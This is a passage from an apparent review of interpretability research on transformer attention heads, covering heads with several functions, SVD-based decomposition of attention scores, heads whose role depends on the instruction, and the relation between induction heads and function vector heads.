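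$$x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_{m,n} u_m v_n\, f_m W_{QK} f_n^{\top}$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $u_m$ is its strength at the current token $i$, and $v_n$ is the strength of feature $n$ at the earlier token $j$. The largest terms show which information made the head attend from token $i$ to token $j$. The formula leaves out constant terms and anything the features don't capture. For the history question, features for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" matched features for "correct answer". Moving the "correct answer" features from one option to another shifted the model's answer, which is good evidence that the model uses this match.

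Kamath and colleagues warned that their labels described only what the heads did on the prompts studied, and that the heads probably had other roles. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. These examples included code for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seemed to find and copy content that the model was about to mention.

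This head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no clusters, but different features were active in each kind of example. For instance, the "about to answer" feature from multiple-choice questions never occurred together with the key feature from the sentiment example. The head might therefore have one function, or many functions that follow the same pattern.

Luger and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by multiplying the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and checking which other features gave a similar result. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, yet the head's weights mapped them close together. In the same way, a matrix that adds a vector's two entries maps the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same value, 1. Query-side features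 behaved similarly. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

The weights are better evidence for a single function than the lack of clusters is, because they show that the head treats different kinds of relevant content alike. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one function, but they checked only a handful of examples, and their description is still too vague to test against every example in a large sample of text.

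Kamath and colleagues found that heads that check whether a statement is right also work across different subjects. The same heads seemed to help the model confirm that a banana is yellow and that 18 + 5 = 23, so calling them colour heads or arithmetic heads would be misleading.

The tokens a head attends to don't always reveal its function, because the head may be responding to information that an earlier head added there. Luger and colleagues studied a head that seems to detect places that don't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had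 added information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Directions within a head

If a head has several functions, its weights may contain separate parts for them. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, looked for such parts with singular value decomposition, which rewrites the head's attention score as

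$$x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(x_i \cdot q_r)(x_j \cdot k_r)$$

Each term has a query direction $q_r$, a key direction $k_r$ and a strength $\lambda_r$. A term adds a lot to the score only if the current token's vector lies partly along $q_r$ and the earlier token's vector lies partly along $k_r$.

In head L11H25 of Llama 3.2 1B, one pair of directions responded to holidays and seasonal events, and another responded to places, including phrases about where someone is from. In a text about Halloween, the head attended from a later "pumpkin" to holiday words. Setting $\lambda_r$ to zero for the holiday pair damaged this attention but did not change the other terms in the head's score.

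That experiment is more convincing than the labels, which a language model generates from examples. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure can also produce plausible labels for random directions. Showing that the holiday direction is a separate unit would also require checking that the head still responds to places as well as it did before.

Singular value decomposition is also limited because it always produces directions at right angles to each other, and a head's functions may not divide up that way. Several functions can share one direction, and a single function can use more than one direction.

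Even the best-known heads may contain such parts. *Beyond Components* (2025) applied a similar method to head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, which are named for copying names. The head's strongest direction responded almost entirely to the first token in the text, and others helped to distinguish people from actions or pick out important names. Detecting the start of the text could be useful for almost any input.

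Directions in the residual stream can be specific too. Gurnee and colleagues found that six directions captured 95% of the variation in the average residual stream vectors for different character counts. When they removed the main character-count directions from an early layer, the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Yet one of the heads that works with line-length information also joins years and words.

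### The same facts with a different instruction

A head can also do different things on two prompts that contain the same information. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using invented networks of points. Each prompt stated which of three connections were present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. Depending on the instruction, the model had to say either whether A connected to C through B or whether A connected to C directly. If only the first two connections are present, the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second.

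For each model, the researchers chose three heads at different depths that helped produce the answer. They shifted an earlier head's output both ways along the direction that separated the two instructions, and measured the effect on a later head. In Falcon-H1 1.5B, changing only the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on another, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 standard deviations of change in the later head per standard deviation of change in the earlier one. Influence also changed with the instruction in the four other models, which had up to 14 billion parameters.

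The instruction itself was different in these prompts, so the heads might have been responding to its wording. The next experiment kept the entire prompt fixed. It used numbered facts, and the question asked about either Fact 1 or Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett then made Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B answer the other question as follows:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask about Fact 1 or Fact 2. Use only pairs where both questions have the same answer.
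2. Average the difference in the residual stream before layer 12, from the number in the question to the end of the prompt.
3. Add this difference while the model reads a prompt that asks about Fact 1.

Without the restriction in step 1, the difference would include information about the answer as well as the question. After the edit, each model switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where they were the same. Random edits of equal size never changed the answer.

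To see what the heads were responding to, the researchers changed one fact at a time and measured how much each head's output changed. The table gives the average squared change before and after the edit, with the written question always about Fact 1:

| Model and head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, L26H9 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, L32H7 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
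| Qwen, L24H17 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, L32H13 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The responses almost exactly changed places. A researcher who used only the first question would have concluded that these heads carry Fact 1.

The effect on later components changed as well. Mohapatra and Bassett measured this with a response map, a matrix that predicts how a later head's output will change after a given change in an earlier head's output. For each prompt, they estimated one map without the edit and one with it, using small artificial changes to the earlier head. They then gave that head the output it would have had if one fact were different, and predicted the later head's response. If the edit made no difference to how the heads interact, the average of the two maps should work about as well as the map for the current condition. These were the mean squared errors:

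| Prediction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| No change in the later head | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |

Using the right map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The maps describe the connection poorly in Qwen, which helps explain the gap. In Gemma, the right map removed 82% of the error from predicting no change, but in Qwen it removed only 19% (last row). The small improvement in Qwen therefore doesn't show that context matters less there. In both models, each map came from the same prompt as the prediction, so these results don't show how well it would work on new prompts.

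A further experiment made the same change to the earlier head in two contexts. The models had to say whether two connections were both present, so if one was absent, the other couldn't affect the answer. In versions of Gemma and Qwen further trained on these tasks, the later head's average squared response was 1.40 and 1.53 times as large, respectively, when the changed connection could affect the answer. Since the change was identical, the difference must come from the surrounding computation. The result was less consistent in Gemma, where it held for only one of the two connections after comparison with random changes.

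These results don't show that the answer depends on these particular heads. When the researchers kept the edit in place but restored one head's original output, they reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so other components evidently caused most of the switch. In both models, the typical head after layer 12 also shifted its response towards the newly requested fact, so the shift is not limited to the four heads in the table.

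### From induction to a summary of the task

Heads can also change their function during training. An important case involves function vectors, which summarise a task that a prompt demonstrates with examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding a function vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

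To score a head, they averaged its output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. A high score means the head's output can supply information about the task that the shuffled examples don't contain. They scored induction by measuring attention on repeated random tokens.

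The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were related. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Many of them had been strong induction heads earlier in training, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw function vector heads turn into induction heads.

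Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps the model learn the more complex mechanism, which then replaces induction. This is plausible, since both need to use earlier examples, but the training history doesn't show that one causes the other. They also consider that some heads may have both functions. Xu found that some heads in Pythia 1B went from induction to acting as attention sinks, so induction can also give way to quite different behaviour.

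The overlap between induction heads and function vector heads also complicates earlier evidence about generic heads. Removing the best induction heads makes models worse at learning from examples, which had suggested that induction matters for many tasks. But in models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as they kept the top function vector heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. The link Bansal and colleagues found in OPT-66B between induction and importance on many tasks may therefore come partly from heads that also carry task information.

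Induction heads still matter for ordinary text. Models predict the 500th token in a text better than the 50th, and in all but the smallest models, removing induction heads changed this gap more than removing function vector heads did. Which kind of head looks more generic therefore depends on whether the test uses solved examples or long passages.

### When the format of the prompt changes

A function vector head is useful for many tasks, but the vector it writes depends on the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the vector also depends on the prompt's format. They used seven relations, including opposites, plurals, and causes and effects, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

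For the same relation, the function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal, but many of the same heads mattered in both formats. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions.

The researchers also patched outputs from one format into another. L31H18 was always among the five heads with the largest effects. Patching a single head from multiple-choice prompts into open English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, while patching in the other direction raised it by at most 0.02. The claim that these heads drive the task in every format therefore has much better support for open questions than for multiple-choice ones. The small effect on multiple-choice questions may mean that the model can't use a vector from open prompts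 to answer them, or that no single head has much effect on such questions.

A further test shows what else the vectors contain. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, followed by "salty". The model was inclined to translate, so they added vectors for opposites from each format to see whether it would say "sweet" instead. They compared function vectors with "concept vectors", built from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. These are the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

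| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors encoded the language or layout of the original prompts as well as the relation. The concept vectors were more stable, but they came from almost entirely different heads. In each model, the top 20 heads for the two kinds of vector had at most four in common. Concept vectors also had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation, and patching did not identify their heads as important. The heads that represent a task most consistently are therefore not the ones that contribute most to performing it.

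### Which unit to classify

The line-width head is probably best treated as separate parts, one for each function. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can keep its functions separate by writing information about years in one direction and about line width in another. As Luger and colleagues point out, a single MLP neuron can't do this because it always writes along the same direction. Later components would need other neurons to tell which meaning applied.

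Dividing the multiple-choice head in the same way would probably be a mistake. Copying many words requires many output directions, even if the head applies only one rule. Several methods divide attention into features with one output direction each, and Luger and colleagues note that this can split a single copying function into many pieces. If their best guess is right, the whole head should count as one unit, with a broader name than "multiple-choice head".

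Descriptions of the heads in the network task need to include the context. "Carries Fact 1" is true for only one question, whereas "carries the requested fact" is true for both. Even this broader label leaves out how the head affects later heads, which also changes with the question. Any claim about that effect should specify the instruction and, for a model still in training, the training stage.

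It makes sense to classify a function vector head separately from its output. The head can be general because it carries information about many tasks, even though each vector it writes is specific to a task and often to a prompt format. Removing the head tests how many tasks depend on it, and replacing its output with one it produced for another task or format tests how specific that information is.
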